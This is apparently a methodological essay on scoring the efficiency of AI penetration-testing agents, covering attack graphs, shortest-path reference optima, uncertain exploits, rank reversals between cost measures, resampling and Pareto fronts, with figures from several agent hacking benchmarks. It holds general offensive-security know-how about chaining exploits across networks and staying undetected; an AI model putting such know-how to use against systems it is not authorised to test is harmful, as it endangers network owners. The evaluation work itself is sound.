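A proof of this kind covers only the edges in the graph. It can't rule out undiscovered flaws in the machines' software, so evaluators can claim completeness only for a stated set of techniques. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) examines planning methods that choose attacks on a model of a network, including one that Core Security has sold since 2010. Core's tool offers users several attacks instead of a single best one because optimality in such a crude model is, as Hoffmann puts it, "relevant, but not reliable, in practice".

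Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested agents on ten networks and wrote a reference solution for each, based on an attack graph, with a working implementation of every task made by hand. They used these solutions to find out where agents went wrong, so the routes had to work but did not have to be the cheapest. An attack succeeds if it captures any one of the network's critical assets. A cost ratio therefore needs the cheapest route to any of these assets, which may not lead to the one the designers had in mind. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) describes handling alternative targets by adding an imaginary machine that the attacker can reach at no cost from each of them. Dijkstra's algorithm can then find the cheapest route to that machine.

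RangeBench guarantees only a working route on each range, the chain that a guided agent completed. Jiang and colleagues leave the background machines out of the attack graph, so the graph would not include any shortcut opened by a flaw in one of those machines.

### When a route is missing

Suppose the evaluators of the invented network overlook Route 3. They would then use 9, the total for Route 2, as the reference optimum for noise, when it should be 4. The table gives the scores of four successful runs. The last column caps the inverse cost ratio at 1, as success weighted by path length does.

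| Run | Noise | Cost ratio, complete graph | Cost ratio, Route 3 missing | Capped inverse, Route 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 3, no waste | 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Route 3, some failed attempts | 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Route 2, no waste | 9 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Route 1, no waste | 12 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

With the cap, the first three runs all get a perfect score, although the third made more than twice as much noise as the first. The uncapped ratios of 0.44 and 0.89 show the error in the graph, so evaluators should publish ratios below 1 without capping them, look for the cause, and fix the graph.

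Some routes missing from the graph never produce a ratio below 1. If an agent on Route 3 took enough unnecessary actions to bring its noise to 10 points, its ratio would be 1.11, which looks like an excellent result on Route 2. Comparing the log of every successful run with the graph is a more reliable check. Any step in the log that has no edge in the graph shows that the graph is incomplete, whatever the ratio.

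After a repair, evaluators have to recalculate the ratios of all earlier runs on that network. Networks that many strong agents have attacked will have had more repairs than new ones, so their calculated optima will be closer to the true ones. A ratio of 1.2 on a new network is therefore weaker evidence of efficiency than the same ratio on one that fifty agents have attacked. Publishing the graph's version number and the number of successful runs checked against it would let readers take this into account.

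### The approximate reference in *Mine Odyssey*

The Minecraft benchmark *Mine Odyssey* shows how gaps arise even when a computer builds the graph. It finds its reference paths with A\*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far, so it explores promising positions first. *SPEAR* (2025), which uses A\* to find the cheapest configuration changes that block attacks on a network, states that the result is guaranteed to be optimal only if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. In a building, the straight-line distance to the goal always meets this condition. Attack graphs have no such distance, but an estimate of zero also meets the condition and turns A\* back into Dijkstra's algorithm.

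The search in *Mine Odyssey* covers positions half a block apart. It allows walking, steps, ladders and limited falls, but not jumping over gaps, swimming or riding button-operated transport. An agent that jumps a gap could therefore travel a shorter distance than the reference, which has to go around. The reference can also be too short, because the model of walls and obstacles is approximate and may let the search pass where a player can't.

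The paper does not report how many runs reached the cap of 1. Dividing the published success weighted by path length by the success rate gives an average capped inverse ratio of 0.63 for the successful runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.68 for those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is already loose because the two models succeeded on different sets of tasks, and the cap could change an average by as much as the 0.05 gap between the models. If a tenth of Astra's successful runs had a true inverse ratio of 1.5, counting them as 1 would lower its average by 0.05.

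The benchmark's designers also walked the task routes themselves to check that a player could complete them. If they had recorded the lengths of those walks, they could have used the shorter of the walk and the computed path as the reference for each task. The same rule would suit intrusion tests, since the reference route should never have a higher cost than the cheapest successful run on record.

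### Edges that do not work

A missing route can make the reference optimum too high, and an edge that doesn't work can make it too low. If the evaluators wrongly believed that an attacker could go straight from D to the goal with 1 point of noise, the optimum would fall from 4 to 2 and every agent's noise ratio would double. No run would expose this mistake, because no agent could use the edge and score below 1, so the evaluators would have to try the edge themselves.

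Reasoning from descriptions of vulnerabilities can easily create such edges. Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of combining vulnerabilities into three-machine chains, with 200 proposed chains for each. When they matched vulnerabilities by the published descriptions of the flaws and services, 91% of the networks started up correctly, but their guided agent completed only 13.5% of the attacks. Matching vulnerabilities by what each exploit needed and provided in an actual attack raised completion to 43.5%. Checking other requirements observed in those attacks, such as a connection back to the attacker, raised it to 60%. Steps that worked separately could still fail in sequence, for example because a firewall blocked that connection or the captured machine lacked a tool.

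Some of the failures came from the agent, though. On the 200 chains from the best method, the agent completed 89 attacks on the first attempt and 31 more after another agent diagnosed the failures. In a separate check, Kimi-K3 retried 150 candidate ranges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to complete and succeeded on 12. An evaluator who deletes an edge after one failed attempt will therefore sometimes delete one that works.

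A program's version number isn't a safe reason to delete an edge either. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) watched an agent called Cochise reject a potentially working exploit because the target's version didn't match, although a mismatch doesn't always prevent an exploit from working. Their own system, built to design attacks for a Singaporean cyber defence exercise, tests exploits instead. It has full access to all 46 machines, lists their software and searches for exploits. It then tries each exploit from a machine in the same part of the network, so that a firewall can't cause a failure. An exploit counts as working only if it creates a file on the target, and the system checks for that file directly instead of relying on the agent's report. The resulting graph can still miss exploits, because the search covers only public vulnerability and exploit databases plus a few misconfigurations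 and deceptions that a language model proposes for each machine.

Evaluators who can't determine whether every edge works could keep two graphs, which no published evaluation of intrusion agents appears to have done. A strict graph would contain only routes that someone has carried out from start to finish, so its optimum would be at least as high as the true one. A generous graph would add every edge that nobody has ruled out. Its optimum would be at most the true one, provided that it contained every working edge and gave none too high a weight. Agent X from the earlier example made 18 points of noise. If the evaluators had carried out Routes 1 and 2 but only suspected that Route 3 existed, X's ratio would lie between 18/9 = 2 and 18/4 = 4.5. The width of that range shows how much the score depends on untested edges.

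### Steps that need several conditions at once

Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that the attacker can take an edge from a single position, but some steps need more than that. To log in to an internal database, for example, an attacker may need both a password and a foothold in the internal network. Suppose each costs 5, including a cost of 3 to capture a mail server that both depend on. The attacker captures the server only once, so the total cost is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

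In an ordinary graph, separate arrows to the database from the password and the foothold would mean that either one is enough. Dijkstra's algorithm would count 5 for one of them and ignore the other, so a flawless run would have a ratio of 7/5, or 1.4, for these steps. Adding the two cheapest routes together would give 10, and the same run would have a ratio of 0.7.

Finding the cheapest way to each prerequisite separately can miss the cheapest route overall. Suppose the attacker could also get the password from a laptop for 4 and the foothold through a wireless network for 4. Each is cheaper than going through the mail server, but together they cost 8, and the mail server provides both for 7.

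For two prerequisites, the evaluator can try every position at which the two routes might separate:

cost of both = the lowest value, over all positions *v*, of d(start, *v*) + d(*v*, first) + d(*v*, second)

Here d is the cost of the cheapest route between two positions. The cost is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 if the routes split at the start and 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 if they split at the mail server. Comparing the possible split points takes little more work than an ordinary shortest-path search.

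Hoffmann explains when the cheapest route is a shortest path. In Core Security's model, an exploit requires control of one machine connected to the target and certain facts about the target's software. The attack never changes those facts, so the planner can check them in advance. Each remaining step goes from one captured machine to another, so if the goal is a single machine, the cheapest plan is the shortest path. If the attacker must capture several machines, the problem can still be solved efficiently as long as their number is fixed. Otherwise it is equivalent to the Steiner tree problem, which is finding the cheapest set of links that connects a given set of points. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

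Joint prerequisites cause the same difficulty, since a step with twenty conditions is like an attack with twenty goals. Suppose that the last step requires twenty passwords, and that each machine on the network holds a few of them and takes the same effort to capture. The cheapest attack captures the smallest group of machines that together hold all twenty. Finding that group is the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

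On a small test network, the evaluator can still find the exact optimum by searching over everything the attacker holds instead of single positions. Tung and colleagues define each state in their attack graph as the set of shells the attacker has (a shell is a command line on a captured machine), and an exploit can require several shells at once. Ten machines with two levels of privilege give 20 possible shells and about a million sets, which a computer can search quickly. The 46 machines in the exercise give 92 shells and about 5 × 10²⁷ sets. Tung and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences of exploits and runs them on the real network. This can find working routes but doesn't prove that any of them is the cheapest.

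A\* can shorten an exact search if its estimate suits joint prerequisites. The higher of the two separate costs, 5 in the first example, is never an overestimate, because getting both prerequisites costs at least as much as getting the more expensive one. The sum, 10, is too high, and using it could make A\* return a route that isn't the cheapest. When an exact search would take too long, the higher cost still gives a lower limit on the answer, and the sum gives an upper limit.

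Jiang and colleagues avoid the difficulty in RangeBench by leaving branching and merging chains out of their experiments. Sarraute and colleagues remove joint prerequisites from their model by representing a stolen password as an unfiltered connection from the machine that holds it to the machine that accepts it. This reduces two conditions to one, but the resulting edge doesn't work if a firewall stands between the two machines.

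### Steps that do not always succeed

Suppose a step costs 4 per attempt and works half the time. If the attacker repeats it until it works, and the attempts are independent, it costs 8 on average. The first attempt costs 4, and half the time the attacker has to start again, so the average cost E satisfies E = 4 + E/2, which gives E = 8. In general, a step that costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p* costs *c*/*p* on average.

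It is often wrong to assume that repeated attempts at an exploit are independent. According to Hoffmann, an exploit works if the target has the right configuration, so trying it twice on the same configuration gives the same result. Hoffmann considers exceptions infrequent, such as exploits that depend on which processes happen to be running. Under this view, an exploit that works half the time works every time on half of the machines, and repeating it on the other half is useless. This changes the average cost. If an attacker tries such an exploit once, at a cost of 4, and switches to a method that costs 10 when it fails, the average is 4 + 10/2 = 9.

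Different exploits can also fail for the same reason. Sarraute and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows two exploits for different programs on one machine, both of which fail if a Windows feature called Data Execution Prevention is on. The machine was vulnerable 30 days earlier, but its user may have installed updates since then. Capturing it earns 100 points and each action subtracts 10. Once a scan suggests that the first program is present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it would gain 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points on average. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance then drops to about 5%, and trying it would lose 5 points on average. A planner that treated the two exploits as independent would still put the chance at 20% and try the second one.

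Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which keeps a probability for every possible configuration and updates it after each scan or exploit. The calculation grows very quickly. Two programs and one protection feature on a single machine give 20 states. Their solver couldn't handle large networks, so they solved single machines and combined the results.

For the reference graph, evaluators can avoid most of this because they know how they configured each machine. If the exploit works there, the edge costs 4, and if it doesn't, there is no edge. If evaluators instead used the average of 8 for an exploit that always works on that machine, an agent that succeeded on its first attempt would have a ratio of 0.5 for that step. The agent does not know the graph and has to scan each machine to learn its configuration, as *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies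 under Partial Observability* (2025) describes.

A few steps are random, for example because they depend on timing, and 8 can be the right weight for these steps. A ratio below 1 then doesn't prove that the graph is wrong, since half of all flawless runs would succeed at the first attempt and have a ratio of 0.5 on that step. An average is more informative because no strategy can beat a correct optimum in the long run, but it takes a fair number of runs. The cost of this step has a standard deviation of 5.7, so the average ratio over ten flawless runs would have a standard error of 0.22.

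The formula *c*/*p* also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. Sarraute and colleagues note that a minority of exploits crash the target when they fail. If the machine stays down, the attacker can't try again and has to find another route, so the edge's weight should account for that detour.

### Whose work sets the price of an edge

An edge weight measured in actions or minutes depends on who carries out the step. The evaluators could run a script, time an expert, or give an agent instructions and record what it does.

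Scripts are the easiest to repeat. Singer and colleagues define a task as a sequence of commands that leads to a new state in the attack graph, and their handmade implementation of each task could supply both the number of commands and the running time. But a script skips the small checks that even a skilled person makes, so its command count and running time are close to a lower limit that few agents will reach. An expert's time includes those checks but takes much more work to obtain. Tung and colleagues report that preparing just two attack paths for the three-day exercise took up to 30 person-months of expert work.

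Mixing these methods within one graph can change which route appears fastest. In the invented network, the last edge of Route 1 takes 50 minutes, which makes Route 2 the fastest at 30 minutes. Suppose the 50 minutes came from an expert working by hand, while the times for Route 2 came from scripts. If a script could do the same step in 15 minutes, Route 1 would take 25 minutes and become the fastest. An agent that wrote such a script would have a time ratio of 25/30, or 0.83, because the evaluators had overestimated the time for that edge.

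Evaluators should record each kind of cost separately, whoever carries out the steps. Hoffmann describes how Core Security's planner combines an exploit's running time and success rate into a single number, but evaluators can't recover the time from that number alone. Sarraute and colleagues use separate terms for an action's duration and its risk of detection because neither determines the other.

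A guided agent is closer to the agents under test than a script or an expert is, because it also makes model calls and occasional mistakes. Jiang and colleagues kept the guided runs from building their ranges and collected four unguided runs per range from Kimi-K3. The guided runs could serve as the denominator for the unguided ones, either for the whole attack or for each hop.

The result would compare two agents rather than measure the distance from an optimum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the guided runs, so the ratio would include differences between that model and Kimi-K3. Some of the accepted chains needed a second attempt after a diagnosis, and if the kept log includes the first attempt, the denominator is too large. With one run per range, the guided agent's variation between runs is also unknown.

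The four networks that share each chain offer a partial remedy. They differ in their background machines, which a guided agent has little reason to touch, so its four runs are nearly repetitions of the same attack. The spread between them would indicate how much the agent's cost varies by chance. After checking that the same steps work in all four networks, an evaluator could use the cost of the cheapest run as the denominator for each. If an unguided run then cost less, its cost should become the new reference.

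## How the choice of weight changes which agent looks efficient

Agent X took Route 1 of the invented network and failed once, which brought its totals to 9 actions, 75 minutes and 18 points of noise. Suppose that agents Y and Z attack the same network without making a mistake. Y takes Route 3 and Z takes Route 2, so their totals are the same as those of the routes. The reference optima are 6 actions, 30 minutes and 4 points of noise.

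| Agent | Actions | Minutes | Noise | Ratio by actions | Ratio by minutes | Ratio by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Route 1, one failure) | 9 | 75 | 18 | **1.50** | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Y (Route 3) | 14 | 45 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.50 | **1.00** |
| Z (Route 2) | 11 | 30 | 9 | 1.83 | **1.00** | 2.25 |

X is the most efficient agent by actions, even though it is the only one that made a mistake. Z is the most efficient by minutes and Y by noise. An evaluator who chose the weight after reading the logs could pick one that favors a particular agent, so evaluators should announce the weight before the first run.

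A rank correlation expresses how far two rankings agree as a single number. Kendall's tau, which bears the name of the statistician Maurice Kendall, does this by looking at every pair of agents:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Of the three pairs that X, Y and Z form, the rankings by actions and by minutes agree only that Z beats Y, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The rankings by actions and by noise disagree on all three pairs, so tau is −1. The rankings by minutes and by noise disagree only about Y and Z, so tau is 0.33. Tau ignores the size of the gaps, so two agents that differ by 1% count as much as two that differ by a factor of ten.

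### What a reversal requires

The argument that the weight decides the ranking has three premises: routes differ in which cost they save, agents differ in the route they take or in what they waste, and these differences are larger than the variation between runs of the same agent.

In the invented network, no single route is cheapest by every weight, but only because the numbers were chosen that way. A real network may have only one route, or one that is cheapest by every weight, and any agent that took it without mistakes would score 1 on every measure. Even then, the choice of weight can change which of two agents looks more efficient if they waste different things. Suppose two agents take Route 1. One fails three times on the first edge, which takes 2 actions and 10 minutes per attempt, and the other fails once on the last edge, which takes 4 actions and 50 minutes. The first agent ends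 with 12 actions and 90 minutes, and the second with 10 actions and 110 minutes, so the second looks more efficient by actions and the first by minutes.

Ranking agents by time instead of by actions gives the same order if the agents that take more actions also take more time. An agent's total time is its number of actions multiplied by its average time per action. An agent that takes fewer actions is therefore slower overall only if its time per action is higher by a larger factor than its action count is lower. Z took 1.22 times as many actions as X, but X took about 3.1 times as long per action (8.3 minutes against 2.7), so X is ahead of Z on actions but behind it on time. If X had needed 3 minutes per action, it would have finished in 27 minutes and stayed ahead. The same rule applies to total noise, with average noise per action in place of time per action.

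The ranking also stays the same under any weight when one agent beats another on every measure. An agent that followed Route 1 without the failure would take fewer actions, finish in fewer minutes and make less noise than X, so it would rank ahead whichever weight the evaluators chose.

Heavy waste can mask differences between routes in the ranking. X beats Z on actions because Route 1 saves 5 actions and X wasted only 3. If X had wasted 6, Z would lead on all three costs despite X's shorter route. Waste on that scale is realistic, given that more than a third of the commands in Happe and Cito's runs were invalid. Reversals that come from the choice of route are therefore most likely among agents that execute well, because the order of clumsy agents depends more on how much each one wastes.

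The argument also assumes that the agents reach the goal. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten vulnerable machines. In preliminary trials, no agent gained full control of any machine, and the best model in the main test completed 35% of the intermediate checkpoints on average. If no run reaches the goal, there are no cost ratios to rank, and comparing steps or tokens shows only how long the agents kept trying.

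### Evaluations that report two costs

RangeBench shows no sign of a reversal, since its four models rank in the same order by median tool calls and by median minutes (tau = 1). But two unrelated rankings of four agents would match exactly one time in 24, so this agreement is weak evidence by itself.

The clearest reversal comes from *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, in which Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 web hacking challenges. They compared Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with three versions of their own agent. The simplest version has only an executor, which plans and runs its own commands. The second adds an evaluator, a second model role that scores the executor's reasoning before each command runs and can make the executor try again. The third also adds a planner, which explores the target first and writes a plan for the other two. The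 last column is calculated from their averages.

| Set-up | Model | Challenges solved | Steps | Dollars | Seconds | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 24.1 | 0.59 | 926 | 38 |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 28.8 | 0.64 | 799 | 28 |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 | 31.6 | 0.90 | 337 | 11 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 45.5 | 1.26 | 285 | 6 |
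| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 | 36.7 | 1.43 | 162 | 4 |

Among the four set-ups that solved 19 challenges, ranking by seconds exactly reverses the ranking by steps (tau = −1), while ranking by dollars gives the same order as steps (tau = 1). Adding the GPT-4.1 agent changes these figures only to −0.8 and 0.8. The planner version took about half as many steps as Claude Code, but each step took six times as long.

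Part of this reversal arises because the step count leaves out the evaluator's calls, while the time includes them. If the evaluator made one call for every step, the version with a planner would have made at least 48 calls and the version without one at least 58, compared with 32 for the executor alone and 46 steps for Claude Code. The planner's own calls would add to the 48. The rankings by this rough count and by seconds have a tau of 0.33. Time therefore agrees much better with model calls than with steps, and the choice of what counts as an action matters here as much as the choice between actions and time.

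The averages also include failed runs. Bouchari and colleagues report that successful runs took about 11 steps in all three GPT-5 versions, so most of the difference in steps comes from failures. The executor alone often reached the 50-step limit, whereas the version with a planner gave up after about 40 steps and failed less often. The reversal still holds when the steps and time of failed runs are spread over the successful ones, which gives 41, 52, 63 and 72 steps per success, in the order of the table's first four rows, and 1,572, 1,439, 673 and 450 seconds. It may not hold among successful runs alone, for which the researchers give no times.

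These agents differ mainly in how much checking they do around each command, so the result supports the premise about kinds of waste but isn't evidence that they took different routes. If the reference time covers only the running time of tools, an evaluator would have to decide whether to count this checking in the agent's total. Leaving it out could make the reversal disappear.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compared two model settings, XHigh and Medium, on reproducing attacks on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. XHigh succeeded on 56 cases, at an average of $4.0 and 19.3 minutes per case, failures included. Medium succeeded on 47, at $4.7 and 33.8 minutes. XHigh did better on all three measures, so it ranks first however dollars and minutes are weighted. Its lead in dollars is small among the successful cases alone, at $2.49 against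 $2.57. Each setting had only one attempt per case, so a repetition could reverse that order.

The eight models in StealthBench can be ranked by how often they solved a task or by how often they solved it discreetly. Kimi K3 has the highest solve rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest rate of discreet solves. Of the 28 pairs of models, 22 have the same order in both rankings, five have opposite orders, and one is a tie because GPT-5.6 Sol and Trinity have the same rate of discreet solves. Kendall's tau is 0.61 if the tie counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Both rankings use success rates, so they don't directly compare two costs.

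The ranking by discretion in successful runs differs more from the ranking by solve rate. Tau between the solve rate and the judges' average score for solved runs is −0.43, consistent with the negative correlation noted earlier.

Dawson and Wood also estimate what the models cost to run. GLM 5.2 is cheapest per solved task at $0.31, and GPT-5.6 Sol is most expensive at $1.12. They are also the cheapest and most expensive per discreetly solved task, at $0.54 and $2.05, and only two pairs of models change places between the two rankings (tau = 0.86). Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest rate of discreet solves, but each one costs $1.08, twice as much as with GLM 5.2. An evaluator with a fixed budget and one with a fixed number of attempts would therefore prefer different models.

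Five pairs of agents change order when ranked by discreet solves instead of all solves, but none of these reversals is reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 leads Kimi K3 on discreet solves by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. The leads in the other four pairs are also smaller than one standard error. These estimates treat the runs as independent, which ignores the uneven mix of tasks.

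### Whether a reversal survives repeated runs

Published evaluations test the premise about variation between runs least. Erdem (2026) reports in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* that earlier studies typically made between one and ten runs per model. Erdem made 100 runs with each of four models on the same target set-up, which had three weak services. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 11.4 iterations per run, each a cycle of one command and its result, and its 100 runs took about 7 hours. The figures were 11.8 iterations and 5.5 hours for qwen2.5-coder, 16.2 and 12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 24.0 and 21 hours for GPT-4o-mini. The rankings by iterations and by time differ only in the order of Claude and qwen, so tau is 0.67.

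That one reversal is probably an accident. The gap in iterations between Claude and qwen could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.36). Claude's average is also too low because an overload at its provider cut short 39 of its runs. Its successful runs averaged 16.1 iterations, about the same as Gemini's overall average.

Erdem checked how much such interruptions mattered with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random run from one set has a higher value than a random run from another, minus the chance that it has a lower one. For iterations, Claude against Gemini gives −0.28 over all runs, which suggests that Claude needs fewer. The figure is 0.07 when only the runs that broke into all three services are counted. The gap between qwen and Gemini also shrinks, from −0.38 to −0.07. Only GPT-4o-mini still differs clearly from the others. Its iteration count is high partly because 49 of its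 56 successful runs continued to the iteration limit after breaking into every service.

The order of the runs can also distort a comparison. Erdem ran each model's 100 attempts as one batch. Claude broke into the web application in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, as its provider became more overloaded. If evaluators alternate the agents, a temporary problem at a provider affects fewer runs of any one agent, and evaluators can spot it by comparing early runs with late ones. They also need to set a rule in advance for repeating runs that a provider's error cut short.

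For experiments with few runs, *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both agents vary equally from run to run, along with an effect size, which gives the difference relative to that variation. The paper warns that a non-significant result from a few runs doesn't show that two agents are equal. To show a reversal, an evaluator would need to test each cost separately and find significant differences in opposite directions. If only one difference is significant, there could be a reversal, a tie on the other cost, or one agent that is better on both.

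Making more comparisons raises the risk of false reversals. Eight agents and four kinds of cost give 28 pairs of agents and 6 pairs of costs, or 168 chances to find a reversal, and some will appear by chance. Erdem made 37 comparisons and corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The correction raised one *p*-value from 0.009 to 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

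Resampling tests the reversal itself. Suppose that X and Z each attack the invented network three times.

| Run | X, actions | X, minutes | Z, actions | Z, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 65 | 11 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 75 | 12 | 33 |
| 3 | 14 | 130 | 13 | 36 |
| Average | 10 | 90 | 12 | 33 |

X averages fewer actions and Z fewer minutes. To resample, the evaluator draws three of X's runs at random, allowing the same run to come up more than once, and does the same for Z. Each run's actions and minutes must stay together, since they describe one attack. The evaluator then recalculates the averages and notes whether X still has fewer actions and Z fewer minutes.

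With so few runs, it is possible to list every outcome. Each agent has 27 equally likely draws, which makes 729 combinations. Z takes fewer minutes in all of them, because its slowest run is faster than X's fastest. X takes fewer actions in 603, so the reversal holds in 83% of the combinations. Most evaluators would want at least 95%. X loses its lead only when a draw includes its third run more than once, and then in two-thirds of the combinations. If each agent had made thirty runs with results in the same proportions, the reversal would hold in more than 99% of resamples.

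Three runs are too few to rely on, because resampling can't produce an outcome that never occurred in them. With more runs, a computer would draw a few thousand samples instead of listing every possible one. If the claim concerns networks in general, the evaluator should draw networks at random first, then runs within each one. A thousand runs on the invented network would establish the order of X and Z there, but not on a network where the quick route is also the quiet one.

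### Costs the agent was never told to save

Even if a reversal survives these checks, the lower-ranked agent may not have done anything wrong. StealthBench's instructions tell the agent to investigate a service for security problems, demonstrate any vulnerability it finds and save the hidden string. Dawson and Wood didn't tell agents to be discreet because they wanted to measure what agents do by default.

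There is a good case for such a test. Dawson and Wood argue that operational discipline is second nature to a human tester, so a client shouldn't have to ask for it. People who deploy these agents may also write instructions as short as the benchmark's, and they would then get the agent's default behaviour. A defender who wants to know how visible an agent's attacks are needs the measurement even if nobody told the agent to be quiet.

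The case is weaker when evaluators treat the result as a measure of skill. If X was told only to reach the goal, it had no reason to prefer Route 3, and its noise ratio of 4.5 doesn't show that it would be loud if asked to be quiet. X also couldn't have avoided a high ratio by choosing another route, because even a flawless run on any of the three totals more than twice the minimum under some weight.

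Agents may also supply an aim of their own. In one StealthBench log, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly noted that it should be careful. It meant that it should save its limited number of requests, but the judges were grading its discretion.

Noise is not the only problem with the rankings by steps, dollars and seconds. The instructions that Bouchari and colleagues describe tell their agents to be systematic and to give up if a challenge seems unsolvable, but not to save steps, money or time. The rankings therefore compare the agents' habits rather than how well they can economize. An agent told to finish quickly might skip the planner or run several commands at once.

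Evaluators could separate habit from ability by testing each agent under several instructions. One version would state only the goal, and each of the others would also name one cost to keep low. If X switched to Route 3 when told to limit noise, its earlier ratio of 4.5 would reflect the instructions. If it took Route 1 again, it might have failed to find Route 3 or misjudged which route was quieter, and the log could help show which. StealthBench has no version that asks for discretion. Dawson and Wood say that the real agents behind its tasks made such mistakes even when explicitly told not to, but they don't report how often.

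Each added instruction increases the number of runs and can also change how often the agent succeeds. An agent trying to use fewer actions may skip the scan that would have revealed the way in. The report should therefore give the success rate under each instruction alongside the ratio.

Some conduct, such as deleting a client's records, deserves blame whatever the instructions were. Evaluators should report it as a breach of duty, separately from any cost ratio.

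## Comparing agents on several costs at once

On the invented network, X leads on actions, Z on minutes and Y on noise. An evaluator who cares about all three costs can compare two agents without choosing between the costs, by checking whether one agent's run dominates the other's. A run dominates another if it matches or beats it on every cost and beats it on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of runs that no other run dominates. Evaluators can draw one front for agents and another for routes.

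### The front of agents and the front of routes

| | Actions | Minutes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (Route 1, one failure) | 9 | 75 | 18 |
| Route 1, no waste | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| Route 2, no waste (Z's run) | 11 | 30 | 9 |
| Route 3, no waste (Y's run) | 14 | 45 | 4 |

Y and Z both took more actions than X, so neither dominates it, and all three agents are on the front of agents. But Route 1 without the failed attempt beats X on every cost, so X is not on the front of routes. That front consists of the three clean routes, none of which dominates another.

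The front of agents depends on which agents were tested. If a fourth agent took Route 1 without a mistake, X would drop off the front even though its own run had not changed. The front of routes changes only when the evaluators correct the reference graph.

Both fronts depend on the list of costs. Route 2 dominates Route 3 if only actions and minutes count, but Route 3 returns to the front once noise counts too. Each extra cost makes dominance rarer. If two agents' costs were unrelated, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1/2 with two costs, 1/4 with three and 1/8 with four. An evaluator needs to settle the list before the test, because adding more and more costs will eventually put every agent on the front.

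Real costs are usually related, so dominance is more common than these figures suggest. On the Linux kernel flaws, for example, the XHigh setting dominated Medium. Over repeated runs, claiming that one agent dominates another requires evidence that its average is lower on every cost. Unlike a search for reversals, this needs no correction for the number of costs, because every test must pass for the claim to hold.

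### Finding the front of routes

*Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a car's navigation system, which can usually offer the shortest, cheapest or fastest route. Dijkstra's algorithm can find each of these separately, because with a single cost it only has to remember the lowest-cost way to reach each position. With several costs, the search has to keep, for each position, a set of partial routes that don't dominate one another, as Salzman, Felner and colleagues explain in *Heuristic-Search Approaches for the Multi-Objective Shortest-Path Problem*.

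Suppose an attacker can reach a position M in three ways: with 2 actions and 6 points of noise, 4 actions and 1 point, or 5 actions and 3 points. The search can discard the third way, because the second dominates it and everything the attacker does after M adds the same amount to both. It has to keep the other two. Suppose there are also two ways from M to the goal, one with 3 actions and 3 points of noise and the other with 5 actions and 1 point. The complete routes are then as follows.

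| To M | From M to the goal | Total actions | Total noise | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 5 | 9 | yes |
| 2 and 6 | 5 and 1 | 7 | 7 | no |
| 4 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 7 | 4 | yes |
| 4 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 9 | 2 | yes |

Both halves of the route with 7 actions and 7 points of noise are undominated, but another route dominates the full route. The search therefore has to check for dominance again at the goal.

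Most algorithms save work by first running Dijkstra's algorithm backwards from the goal, once for each cost. This gives the minimum remaining cost of each kind from every position. The search can then drop a partial route if its costs so far plus these minimums are no better, on any cost, than those of a complete route it has found. Suppose only actions and minutes count on the invented network, and the search has found Route 2, with 11 actions and 30 minutes. At D, an attacker has used 3 actions and 10 minutes and needs at least 11 and 35 more. That makes at least 14 actions and 45 minutes, so the search can ignore everything beyond D. *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots* (2026) uses the same minimums, runs several searches in parallel, and returns one route for every combination of costs on the front.

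At the start, the three reference optima, or lowest possible values, are 6 actions, 30 minutes and 4 points of noise. Researchers call this combination the ideal point. No route on the invented network reaches it, because each optimum comes from a different route.

The front can be very large. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and at each one the attacker must either take some number of actions or make the same number of points of noise. That number is 1 at the first stage and doubles at each later stage, reaching 512 at the tenth. Every route's actions and noise points then add up to 1,023, so a route with fewer actions always makes more noise, and no route dominates another. All 1,024 routes are therefore on the front, and with twenty stages there would be more than a million.

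Attack graphs are unlikely to produce fronts like this if their costs are small whole numbers. The front over actions and noise can contain only the lowest noise total for each number of actions, so if no sensible route takes more than 100 actions, the front has at most about 100 combinations. A third cost raises the limit to one combination for every pair of action and noise totals, and finely measured costs, such as time in seconds, allow many more.

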